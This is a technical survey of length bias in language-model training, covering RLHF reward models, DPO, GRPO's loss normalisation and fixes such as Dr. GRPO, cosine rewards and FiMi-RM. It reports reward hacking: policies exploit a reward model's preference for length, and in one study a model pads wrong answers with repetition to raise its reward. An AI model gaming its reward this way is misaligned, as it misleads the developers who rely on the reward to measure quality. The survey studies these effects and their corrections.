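They also added mismatched pairs, in which the rejected answer belonged to a different prompt. This lowered the correlation between length and reward in all three settings without reducing accuracy. In RLCD the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43, yet the policy's responses grew from 94 tokens under standard PPO to 112. A weaker correlation in the reward model does not guarantee shorter output, because the policy can still exploit whatever dependence on length remains.

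Singhal and colleagues concluded that reward models were the main source of the bias. The Stack result is good evidence for this, because changing the data changed both the length and the preferred model while the PPO method stayed the same. The failures in the other two settings suggest that the data must also contain something else for the reward model to learn.

### Why DPO lengthens answers without a reward model

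DPO can also make answers longer, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Park and colleagues used it to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH and TL;DR. The model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and many were well outside the data's usual range of lengths. Weaker KL penalties produced longer answers.

To find the cause of DPO's length problem, Park and colleagues used the reward that DPO defines implicitly, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more likely training has made a response. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the comparison data, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on answers that the trained policy wrote. They concluded that, much as in ordinary RLHF, the reward looks unbiased on the data but favours length once the policy produces answers unlike those in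 the data.

But some of that correlation would appear even if the policy had learned no preference for length. The implicit reward is the sum of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the response's tokens. When the policy samples its own next token, the expected value of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. If it averages 0.2 per token and β is 0.1, a 100-token response gets an implicit reward of about 2 and a 200-token response gets about 4, because the sum has more terms. For answers from the comparison data, the average can be negative, because the policy didn't sample them.

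The 30 to 46% is therefore probably an overestimate of how much the reward favours length itself. The doubling in length is more direct evidence that DPO pushed the policy beyond its training data. A developer who checked only the training answers, where the correlation was low, would have found nothing wrong.

In one run of ordinary DPO on the HH dataset, answers became almost twice as long within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about that point. Over the rest of the two full passes, only the length and the distance from the starting model kept rising. A version of DPO with a length term improved steadily over the same period. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO gained quickly from the judge's preference for longer answers and then failed to learn subtler features of the preferred answers.

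### How repeated rounds compound the effect

Some developers run DPO several times. In each round, the current model writes two answers to each prompt, a reward model picks a winner, and DPO trains the model on the pairs. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model. The first round used existing answers from a preference dataset. In the other two, a 34-billion-parameter reward model picked the winners.

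Each round used the latest model as its reference, so the KL penalty no longer held the policy near the original starting point. If every round reached the optimum for the same reward, the policy after $k$ rounds would be

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(k\,r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Three rounds would have the same effect as one round with β divided by three. In the earlier example of a small bonus per token, one round made the answer with 100 extra tokens 7.4 times more likely relative to the shorter one, and three rounds would make it about 400 times more likely. Actual training differs from this idealisation because DPO trains on only a limited set of pairs, but a moving reference still allows a small bias to build up.

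On AlpacaEval's measure of length, the starting model's answers averaged 1,376. After one round of training they averaged about 2,060, close to GPT-4's figure, and by the third round they averaged about 5,600, nearly three times GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues also trained a variant with a length penalty from the second round on, because first-round answers were already about as long as those of leading models. This variant's third-round answers averaged 2,045.

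The scores in the last two columns come from benchmarks with different questions. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult user requests, and MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| DPO on first-round data | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
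| Three rounds, no penalty | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, length penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

Without the penalty, the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate nearly doubled between the first and third rounds, while the Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores fell, so a developer who watched only AlpacaEval would have continued training. The length-controlled rate also rose, from 29.6% to 45.5%, so the later rounds probably improved some answers as well as lengthening them. The paper's text gives this last figure as 12%, apparently by mistake, since the two win rates differ by 12 points.

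On one test question, about why the moon is visible during the day, the penalty removed repetition but did not make the explanation correct. The unpenalised model gave six numbered reasons and a summary, then a step-by-step breakdown that repeated most of them, then a third list "to clarify the points above". The angle between the sun and the moon appears in all three lists. The penalised model gave five reasons and one summary. Both answers contain errors. The long one includes the claim that a full moon appears brighter than the sun, and the short one includes the claim that the moon is easiest to see by day near new moon, when it is almost invisible.

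The penalised model also got worse at mathematics. The starting model scored 72.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The score rose to 73.7% after the first round of training, then fell to 66.4% after the second and 65.8% after the third. The length penalty and training on the model's own answers both began in the second round, so either or both could have caused the drop. Liu and colleagues report no GSM8K score for the unpenalised model, so we can't separate the two effects.

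### Newer reward models can penalise verbosity

Developers have since tried to remove length bias from reward models by selecting training data more carefully. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four newer reward models and one from 2023 based on DeBERTa, an older and smaller kind of language model. The newer ones included Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

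To test reward models for length bias, researchers used GSM8K, a set of math word problems, because an answer to a word problem can grow longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, they collected a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a verbose version of the correct answer. They asked a language model to write the verbose versions at two to three times the original length. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the ordinary correct answers 171 and the verbose ones 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is ordinary or verbose.

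The first two columns of figures show how often each reward model did so. The third gives the correlation between length and score across RewardBench 2, and the fourth gives the correlation among 64 responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, averaged over prompts.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer preferred | Verbose correct answer preferred | Correlation, RewardBench 2 | Correlation, AlpacaEval |
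|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |

DeBERTa has an extreme bias toward longer answers. It couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when they were of similar length, but its apparent accuracy rose to 83.7% when the correct answer was much longer. It would presumably favour a wrong answer just as readily if that were the longer one.

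Lengthening the correct answer had the opposite effect on all four newer models, making them more likely to choose the wrong one. The AllenAI model lost 25 points. A reward model can reasonably deduct something for padding, since the reader has to get through it, but a padded correct solution is still more useful than a short wrong one. Some of the drop might also come from mistakes that the rewriting model introduced, which a good reward model should penalise.

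Newer reward models do not always prefer short answers. Three of the four still had a slight positive correlation between length and score on AlpacaEval, and all four had a clearer one on RewardBench 2. On a separate set of unpadded GSM8K responses, their average correlations were between −0.02 and 0.03, compared with 0.30 for DeBERTa. Ordinary variation in length hardly affected their scores on mathematics, but nearly tripling the length had a clear effect.

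The RewardBench 2 correlations are hard to interpret because they pool answers to different prompts. A request for an essay draws longer answers than a request for a date, and the reward model may give the essays higher scores for reasons unrelated to length. Correlations among answers to the same prompt avoid this problem and better match training, where methods such as GRPO compare rollouts for one prompt. These correlations can still reflect real differences in quality.

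Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty on verbosity to developers' efforts to remove the old bias, which may have overcorrected it. This is plausible, but the older and newer models also differ in size, architecture and training data. The three Skywork models share a training method but lost anywhere from 7.5 to 13.9 points, so the underlying language model seems to matter too. Training the same model with and without the data selection would be a better test of the explanation.

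Developers choosing a reward model today have reason to measure the direction of its length bias. Adding a length penalty to the AllenAI model's scores on mathematics, for example, could make an existing problem worse.

### When a longer answer deserves its score

Some preference for longer answers is justified, because they can contain more information. For example, an explanation of how to read a railway timetable may be more helpful if it also covers the symbols for weekday-only trains. The length-only experiment by Singhal and colleagues offers some support for this.

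That experiment also tested the longest of eight responses sampled from the starting model. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons with ordinary responses from the same model, while the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, the selected responses were again longer than the trained policy's but won 52% of comparisons, compared with 64% for the policy. Because the shorter responses won more often on both datasets, the simulated annotators can't simply have been rewarding token count.

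Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the policy reached its target length by writing more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, responses in WebGPT and RLCD became longer still and their win rates fell to 53% and 51%. This suggests that pressure towards length can improve content, at least when the starting model's answers are too brief and another constraint limits padding. In Stack, all these methods won between 57% and 59%, so that setting doesn't help to distinguish between the explanations.

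The policy trained with the balanced Stack reward model, however, wrote much shorter answers than standard PPO, and the annotators still preferred them. Any bias the annotators had towards length would have favoured the standard model, so at least some of the length in its answers was unnecessary.

To separate deserved from undeserved preference, a tester has to vary length and content independently. For the timetable question, that takes three answers:

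- a short answer that explains the rows and columns
- a padded answer with the same information and 100 extra tokens of restatement
- a fuller answer, as long as the padded one, that uses the extra tokens to explain the symbols

Suppose a reward model scores a short answer, a padded version with the same information, and a fuller answer as long as the padded one. It is rewarding length if it scores the padded answer above the short one, and responding to content if it scores the fuller answer above the padded one. A reward model could do both, in which case a correction should remove its preference for padding without changing its preference for information.

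Fein and colleagues apply the same principle in their mathematics test, which varies length while holding correctness fixed. By their standard, a reward model's scores may correlate with length across all responses, but extra words shouldn't change the reward when the answer is equally correct. The 55.7% preference for longer answers in WebGPT could reflect a liking for length or for information, because those answers also differed in content.

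The test is harder to run on open-ended requests, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge. A program can check that a verbose solution still ends in the right number, but only a reader can judge whether an extra paragraph about timetable symbols was worth having. That judgement depends on who asked, since a regular commuter may already know what the symbols mean.

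## How training on checkable answers lengthens reasoning

Verifiable rewards remove people's preference for long answers from training, but models trained on them still tend to write more as training goes on. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 2025. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which had only learned to continue text, with rewards based on checking its answers. The model's responses grew steadily longer while its reasoning improved.

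In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned the common view that this growth showed the model learning to reflect on its own work. They gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, and found that it already wrote "wait" and "aha" and went back to verify its steps. R1-Zero reflected more often, but more reflection didn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. Liu and colleagues traced part of the growth to a division in GRPO's loss. The reward also contributes, because it doesn't penalize extra tokens.

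### Extra steps cost nothing

In the earlier example of checking, 450 extra tokens per problem raised the number of correct answers from 80 to 84 out of 100. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a token. With $R$ for the reward, $T$ for the number of tokens and $\lambda$ for the price of each, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[T].$$

Checking adds 0.04 to the first term and 450λ to the penalty, so it raises the reward if λ is below about 0.00009. A reward that depends only on the final answer sets λ to zero, so checking raises it, and so would another round of checks that corrected just one answer in a thousand.

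*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of reasoning, that training with λ at zero produces overthinking. Only the context window, the most text a model can process at once, then limits the length of responses. The paper adds that a model trained to imitate such responses also overthinks. A correctness reward discourages extra reasoning that turns right answers into wrong ones, but it has no effect on extra reasoning that is merely useless.

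In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B on long reasoning from a stronger model, then trained them with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and a context window of about 16,000 tokens. Both models' responses grew longer until many exceeded the window, and accuracy fell. Responses that exceeded the window received no reward, so the window acted as a crude length penalty and the share of overlong responses levelled off below 100%.

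Reasoning also gets longer on problems that don't need it. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked problems on which all of the model's responses were correct and found that reinforcement learning still lengthened the responses. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on easy and hard problems alike. Under GRPO with a plain correctness reward, a problem causes no update when every rollout is correct, so the added length probably carried over from harder problems.

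Sometimes, though, responses get shorter. *LORE* (2025) describes a model that judges how well an item matches a search query, and its responses became shorter as reinforcement learning improved it. When Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B without the fine-tuning on long reasoning, its score on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%. Its responses shrank and then lengthened again, but never exceeded their original length. A correctness reward may do little to lengthen responses when a task needs only a few clear steps or the model already writes at length.

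### The bias in GRPO's loss

Because the original GRPO objective averages within each response first, each update follows, apart from the clipping rule and the KL penalty, the gradient of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\log \pi(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $n_i$ the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $A_i$ its advantage. Apart from the factor 1/G, which all rollouts share, each token gets a push of $A_i/n_i$. In a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, that is −0.01 per token if the answer has 100 tokens and only −0.001 if it has 1,000. In a right answer with an advantage of +1, the pushes are +0.01 and +0.001.

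The effect on length is easiest to see at a single decision. Suppose two rollouts share their first 99 tokens, which contain a mistake that neither recovers from. One stops at token 100 and the other continues to token 1,000. Both are wrong and have an advantage of −1. If the policy stops at that point with probability $p$, the average push on the log-odds of stopping is

$$p(1-p)\left(\frac{-1}{100}-\frac{-1}{1000}\right) = -0.009\,p(1-p).$$

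The push is negative, so training makes stopping less likely even though continuing achieved nothing. If the shared tokens had led both rollouts to a right answer, the push would be +0.009 p(1−p), which favours stopping. If both rollouts' losses were divided by the same number, the push would be zero in either case. GRPO's original loss therefore trains a model to finish quickly when its reasoning is going well and to continue when it is going badly, to the extent that the text of failing reasoning differs from that of sound reasoning.

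Liu and colleagues found the same bias outside GRPO. All five popular open-source implementations of PPO they examined divided by response length, although the published PPO formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the step over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. Yeo and colleagues used one of the five, OpenRLHF, so the loss as well as the reward may have contributed to the growth in response length in their runs.

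*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same account of the bias and tests it with a simpler fine-tuning method. A model trained on both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right ones, as the formula predicts.

The size of the effect is less certain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is minor in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong responses to each training step roughly balance, and that it matters more in GSPO, the variant that clips whole responses. But even if the contributions balance on average, wrong answers could still get longer while right ones get shorter.

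The effect also depends on how much lengths vary among rollouts for the same prompt, because dividing by length hardly changes the rollouts' relative weights if their lengths are similar. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that GRPO's original loss made training unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where wrong responses became much longer than right ones. For that model, the standard deviation of length within a prompt was 1.10 times the mean at the start of training. It was 0.45 times the mean for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the same loss worked without trouble there.

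### What Dr. GRPO and DAPO change

Liu and colleagues propose a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It stops dividing by response length and by the standard deviation of the rewards. In code, it divides every response's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum length. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, still divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but replaces division by each response's length with division by the total number of tokens in the group.

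Suppose a group of four rollouts contains two answers of 100 tokens, one right and one wrong, and two of 1,000 tokens, also one right and one wrong. The table shows the push on the two wrong answers. It omits the factor 1/G, scales DAPO to match, and uses 1,000 as the constant for Dr. GRPO.

| Loss | Each token of the short answer | Each token of the long answer | Whole short answer | Whole long answer |
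|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | −0.01 | −0.001 | −1 | −1 |
| DAPO | −0.0018 | −0.0018 | −0.18 | −1.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.0005 | −0.0005 | −0.05 | −0.5 |

Differences between the rows matter little, because the learning rate can compensate for them. Within each row, the original loss gives both answers the same total weight, while the newer losses give the long answer ten times as much weight as the short one.

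Removing the standard deviation also keeps a small length bonus from being magnified. In the earlier case of eight correct rollouts with a bonus of 0.001 per token, GRPO turned rewards of 1.02 and 1.06 into advantages of −1 and +1. Dr. GRPO would give advantages of −0.02 and +0.02.

Liu and colleagues compared the two losses on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, trained on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Responses lengthened under both losses as the reward rose, so GRPO's loss can't explain all of the growth. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this, and the model trained with it gave substantially shorter wrong answers on five benchmarks and was no less accurate. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar difference.

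The experiment is good evidence that GRPO's normalisation adds useless length. It doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong.

DAPO's developers wanted long responses to have more influence on training. With the original loss, the model learned too little from each token of a long, good solution, and the loss did too little to suppress the gibberish and repeated words they often saw in very long responses. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, adding their changes one at a time. Accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, rose from 30% with plain GRPO to 50% with all the changes.

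The new loss accounted for only one point of that gain, from 41% to 42%. Earlier changes, including a penalty for overlong responses, had already raised the score from 30% to 41%, and the loss might have contributed more or less if it had been added at a different point. *DAPO* reports that the loss mainly helped by making training more stable and the growth in length healthier. Responses still got longer, which the developers accepted because they saw long reasoning as part of what made the model better.

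### What happened when length earned a reward

Yeo and colleagues tried to control the growth by putting length into the reward. Their cosine reward gives right answers a higher score than wrong ones, favors short right answers over long right ones, and penalizes long wrong answers less than short wrong ones. The last rule is meant to encourage the model to keep reasoning when it is unlikely to be right yet.

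For each kind of answer, the reward follows half a cosine wave from $r_0$ at length zero to $r_L$ at the maximum length:

$$r(L) = r_L + \frac{r_0-r_L}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right).$$

A response that reaches the maximum length gets a separate penalty. Suppose the maximum is 16,000 tokens and, as length increases, the reward for right answers falls from 2 to 1 while the reward for wrong answers rises from −2 to 0. A right answer gets about 1.85 at 4,000 tokens and 1.15 at 12,000, while a wrong answer gets about −1.71 and −0.29. Tripling the length therefore raises the reward for a wrong answer by about 1.4 points and lowers the reward for a right one by about 0.7.

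On Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine reward kept length and training accuracy much steadier than the plain reward did, and it improved test results. Length depended heavily on the reward settings. It increased sharply when longer right answers earned more, and it also increased when the reward for right answers was low relative to the one for wrong answers. Yeo and colleagues interpret the latter effect as learned risk aversion, since a model with little to gain from being right needs more confidence in an answer before it stops.

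With enough training, the model began to increase its reward on hard questions without solving them, by repeating itself to make its responses longer. When the model never solves a problem, every rollout is wrong, so the reward depends only on length and rises from −1.71 to −0.29 as responses get longer. Repetition is the easiest way to add tokens. The word "alternatively", which Yeo and colleagues counted as a sign that the model was trying another approach, became less common at the same time.

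They responded with a penalty on repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. The penalty worked better when they applied it to the repeated tokens rather than to the whole response, presumably because the model could then learn which tokens to avoid. It made responses shorter and improved test results. When the model is less accurate in training, the cosine reward has more wrong answers to lengthen, so the repetition penalty has to be stronger.

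An n-gram penalty also misses points repeated in different words. For small reasoning models, *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) combines such a penalty with a comparison between each sentence and the earlier sentence closest to it in meaning. The comparison should catch some paraphrases, but it could also penalise a legitimate second check of the same calculation.

The problem persists in newer models. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) rewarded long reasoning and compared responses to the same questions at different stages of training. Later increases in length tended to coincide with more cyclic reasoning, in which the model repeats steps.

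### Telling exploration from padding

Extra reasoning is useful exploration if it tries a different method, finds an error or rules out a wrong answer. Exploration and padding can both begin with "wait" or "alternatively", so counting such words is a poor way to tell the two apart.

A model that switches approaches more often does not necessarily reason better. Yeo and colleagues found an example while adjusting the discount factor, which sets how much credit for a right answer goes to tokens long before it. A low factor gives most of the credit to the last steps before the answer. Under this setting, the model switched approaches more often but scored worse, because it abandoned any approach that didn't quickly produce a correct answer.

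Counting words such as "wait" and "however" also failed to measure useful reflection in *Anti-Length Shift*. These words became more common on problems that the model already solved every time, so there were no wrong answers to correct. Reflection might have made some correct answers more reliable, but this would not have raised accuracy, which was already at its maximum.

Repetition is the clearest case of padding, since a second identical passage adds no information. To check whether other text is padding, the evaluator can compare the model's first and final answers, as described earlier, on problems that the model sometimes gets wrong.

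### Why long wrong answers don't prove that length causes error

Wrong answers are usually longer than right ones, but this may be because harder problems lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. The pattern therefore doesn't show that extra length causes mistakes. Problem difficulty could also explain the results of *Know When to Stop*.

Suppose a model answers 100 easy problems in 2,000 tokens each and gets 90 right, then answers 100 hard ones in 8,000 tokens each and gets 30 right. Within each set, right and wrong answers are equally long. Across both sets, however, the 120 right answers average 3,500 tokens and the 80 wrong ones average 7,250. A developer who capped responses at 4,000 tokens because of these averages would lose all 30 right answers to the hard problems.

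Comparing responses to the same question removes this difference in difficulty. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, use such comparisons to estimate the best length for each question during training. The chance that a response of length $l$ is correct is proportional to how common that length is among correct responses, divided by how common it is among all responses. If both distributions are Gaussian, with mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$ for all responses and $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$ for correct ones, accuracy peaks at

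$$l^{*} = \frac{\mu_2/\sigma_2^2-\mu_1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_2^2-1/\sigma_1^2},$$

provided that $\sigma_1$ is larger than $\sigma_2$. If all responses average 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and correct ones average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 1,500, the estimated best length is about 3,700 tokens.

The estimate is sensitive to sampling error. If the second standard deviation were 1,800 instead of 1,500, the best length would drop to about 740 tokens, and a small group of rollouts is not enough to distinguish reliably between 1,500 and 1,800. Hu and colleagues keep the estimate within the range of lengths in the group and acknowledge that the Gaussian assumption is highly idealised.

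Even a perfect estimate would not show whether length causes errors, because length can predict error very well among answers to the same question without causing it. A rollout with an early mistake may reach a contradiction and then generate thousands of tokens looking for the source. In that case the error caused the length, and stopping sooner would only have produced a shorter wrong answer. GRPO's loss is another reason for wrong answers to be long.

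To test whether length causes error, researchers have to change the length and measure accuracy. The Dr. GRPO experiment partly did this. Wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy stayed about the same, so most of the removed text probably neither helped nor did much harm.

Rewarding short reasoning doesn't necessarily keep wrong responses short. When *To Think or Not to Think* trained Qwen3-4B with such a reward, responses at first became shorter with no loss of correctness. Later in training, the average length rose again, mainly because wrong responses got longer.

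### How long reasoning should be

Nohara and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of length-control methods. They trained three models many times, varying the method and its strength, and tested each resulting policy on the same mathematics and coding problems, so problem difficulty can't explain the differences between policies.

In most cases, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The contrast was clearest for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where a policy trained with a length penalty scored 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens per response, while the policy trained without one scored 19.5% using more than 12,000. Truncation didn't cause such declines. Nohara and colleagues checked this on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the pattern remained when they doubled the response limit to 64,000 tokens.

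On AIME 2025, however, the two Qwen3 models kept improving as their outputs grew longer. Accuracy rose from 27.4% to 35.6% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The same model could therefore peak on AIME 2024 while still improving on AIME 2025, so no single target length would be best for both exams. AIME 2025 was the hardest of the four mathematics tests, and Nohara and colleagues suggest that even the policies with the longest outputs hadn't reached the best length for it.

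They also looked at why accuracy falls when responses are too long. They sampled many responses to each problem and recorded the most frequent answer. As responses got longer, that answer was right on a growing share of problems, even where average accuracy fell. Average accuracy fell because individual responses differed from the most frequent answer more often.

Suppose a short policy and a long policy are each sampled many times on the same ten problems. The short policy's most frequent answer is right on five problems and appears in 90% of the samples for each, so it scores 45%, ignoring lucky answers to the other problems. The long policy's most frequent answer is right on six problems but appears in only 65% of the samples, so it scores 39%. The short policy is therefore better for someone who takes one answer per problem. A majority vote over many samples would solve more problems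 with the long policy, but every sample takes compute to generate.

The amount of training matters as well. When Yeo and colleagues trained Llama with context windows of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on the same number of samples, the 8,000-token window gave the best results. They suggest that a model needs more training before it can make full use of a larger window.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, argue that developers can allow too little reasoning during training if they judge by accuracy on the training task. They trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO to solve polynomial equations, each with a different cap on response length, from 128 to 4,096 tokens. On new polynomial problems, accuracy peaked at a cap of 256 tokens. On mixed arithmetic, which the models hadn't trained on, accuracy kept improving up to the largest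 cap. The results were the same when every model could use 4,096 tokens in testing, so the difference came from training.

The models with small caps seem to have learned a shortcut, which was to give answers with little working. For a long time they earned almost no reward. Then their responses suddenly became much shorter and the reward began to rise. The shortcut was good enough for polynomials but carried over poorly to other problems.

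Xue and colleagues construct a simple mathematical case to show how this can happen. A model has to learn to double its input. One part of the model can multiply by at most 1.1 at each step of reasoning, and another can memorise the answers to training inputs but doesn't help on new ones. With one step, the first part can multiply the input by only 1.1, so memorisation makes up the difference in training, and the squared error on new inputs is at least (2 − 1.1)² = 0.81. With eight steps, the first part can multiply by up to 1.1⁸, or about 2.14, which is enough to double the input. A small penalty on both parts then makes training rely mostly on the first, and the error on new inputs is at most 0.056. The training error is below 0.006 in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the difference.

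The case is artificial, and the language model experiment used one small model and two narrow kinds of problem. Xue and colleagues don't claim the effect is universal, since some shortcuts might survive longer reasoning.

Their result is compatible with accuracy peaking at an intermediate length, because their largest cap, 4,096 tokens, is well below the 6,600 at which Qwen3-4B-Base did best on AIME 2024. They also raised the cap without rewarding longer output, so the experiment doesn't support a length bonus. On the other side, Nohara and colleagues tested their models on the same kinds of problems they had trained them on, which can't show whether a policy with shorter reasoning has become worse at unfamiliar ones. A developer who wants shorter reasoning would need to test on some unfamiliar problems before settling on a length.

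## How to take length out of preference-based rewards

No program can check an explanation of how to read a railway timetable, so a developer who wants shorter explanations has to correct a reward based on people's preferences. The developer can correct the comparisons, the reward model trained on them, the scores it produces, or the objective that trains the policy. The first two options require retraining the reward model. Correcting the scores takes less compute, but it can't make up for what the reward model never learned about content.

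These corrections should not remove every link between length and reward, because a fuller answer is sometimes better. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which length corrections were often too strong and made the resulting models worse.

### Comparisons that separate content from length

Singhal and colleagues balanced their comparisons by deleting pairs, which in one dataset left the reward model barely better than guessing. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, add new pairs instead. They call these pairs counterfactual because each shows how an answer would look if only its length or only its content changed.

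Suppose a reward model scores answer A, with 400 tokens, higher than answer B, with 150. A language model condenses A to about 150 tokens while keeping its meaning. If the reward model now scores B higher than the condensed A, the original ranking depended on A's length. Kim and colleagues make several such rewrites for each pair and call the pair length-biased if more than half of them reverse the ranking. They then train the reward model to score B higher than the rewrites that reversed it.

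They also write versions of A that keep its length but have worse content, for example with details removed or facts replaced. The reward model learns to prefer the original A to these. Because the lengths match, it can only tell them apart by their content.

Kim and colleagues sampled 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won and used GPT-4o-mini to write about 945,000 variants. They found length bias in 47% of the pairs. The rate across all comparisons is probably lower, because their sample excluded pairs in which the shorter answer had won.

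The method depends on the reward model scoring content correctly once the lengths match. If condensing A removed a useful warning, the reward model might score B higher for that reason, and training on the new label would lead it to undervalue A. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to discard rewrites that changed the meaning, but a classifier can miss one lost sentence.

The original 3-billion-parameter reward model agreed with people on 24.9% of Chatbot Arena comparisons in which they had preferred a much shorter answer, and the retrained model agreed on 49.3%. Light fine-tuning, which trained only a small set of added weights, did not improve agreement (24.8%).

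An agreement of 49.3% is still no better than chance. On the first version of RewardBench, a general test of reward models, average accuracy rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%, also close to chance. The retraining removed a strong preference for length but didn't make the reward model good at recognising quality.

The policy trained with the modified reward model nevertheless improved. Its length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained with the original reward model, and its answers were a little over half as long. Its ordinary win rate was also higher, at 32.6% compared with 28.5%. These are small, old models, and a stronger reward model would have less bias to remove.

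### Separating length inside the reward model

ODIN, a design from 2024, needs no new comparisons. It replaces the reward model's single output layer with two, called the length head and the quality head. The sum of their scores is trained to predict which answer people preferred. Training also pushes the length head's score to correlate with length and the quality head's score to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length head and uses only the quality head's score as the reward.

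Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* that a quality score can depend on length even when its correlation with length is zero. Suppose answers of 100, 300 and 500 tokens score 2, 1 and 2. The correlation is zero, but a policy could raise its score by lengthening a 300-token answer to 500 tokens.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore estimate the shape of the bias before removing it. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model. A small second network sees only the length of each answer and learns to produce a score, $\hat r$, that follows the reward model's score $r$ as closely as possible. The reward model then trains on the loss

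$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)+\big|\rho(r,\hat r)\big|,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch. The first term keeps the reward model's predictions close to people's preferences, and the second removes whatever length alone could predict. The two networks take turns to train, eight steps at a time, because the bias changes as the reward model does.

The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty per token fits such a curve badly. Suppose the bias adds 0.02 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, and a developer subtracts 0.01 points per token throughout. A 100-token answer still scores 0.5 points higher than an equally good 50-token one, while a 300-token answer scores 1 point lower than an equally good 200-token one. The bend at 100 tokens comes from Anthropic's HH conversations,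 where answers are short, so the curve is likely to differ on other data.

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The accuracy columns show how often each reward model agreed with people, and the last two columns describe a policy trained with DPO on pairs that reward model labelled. The win rate is against the policy's starting model.

| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
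|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 174 |

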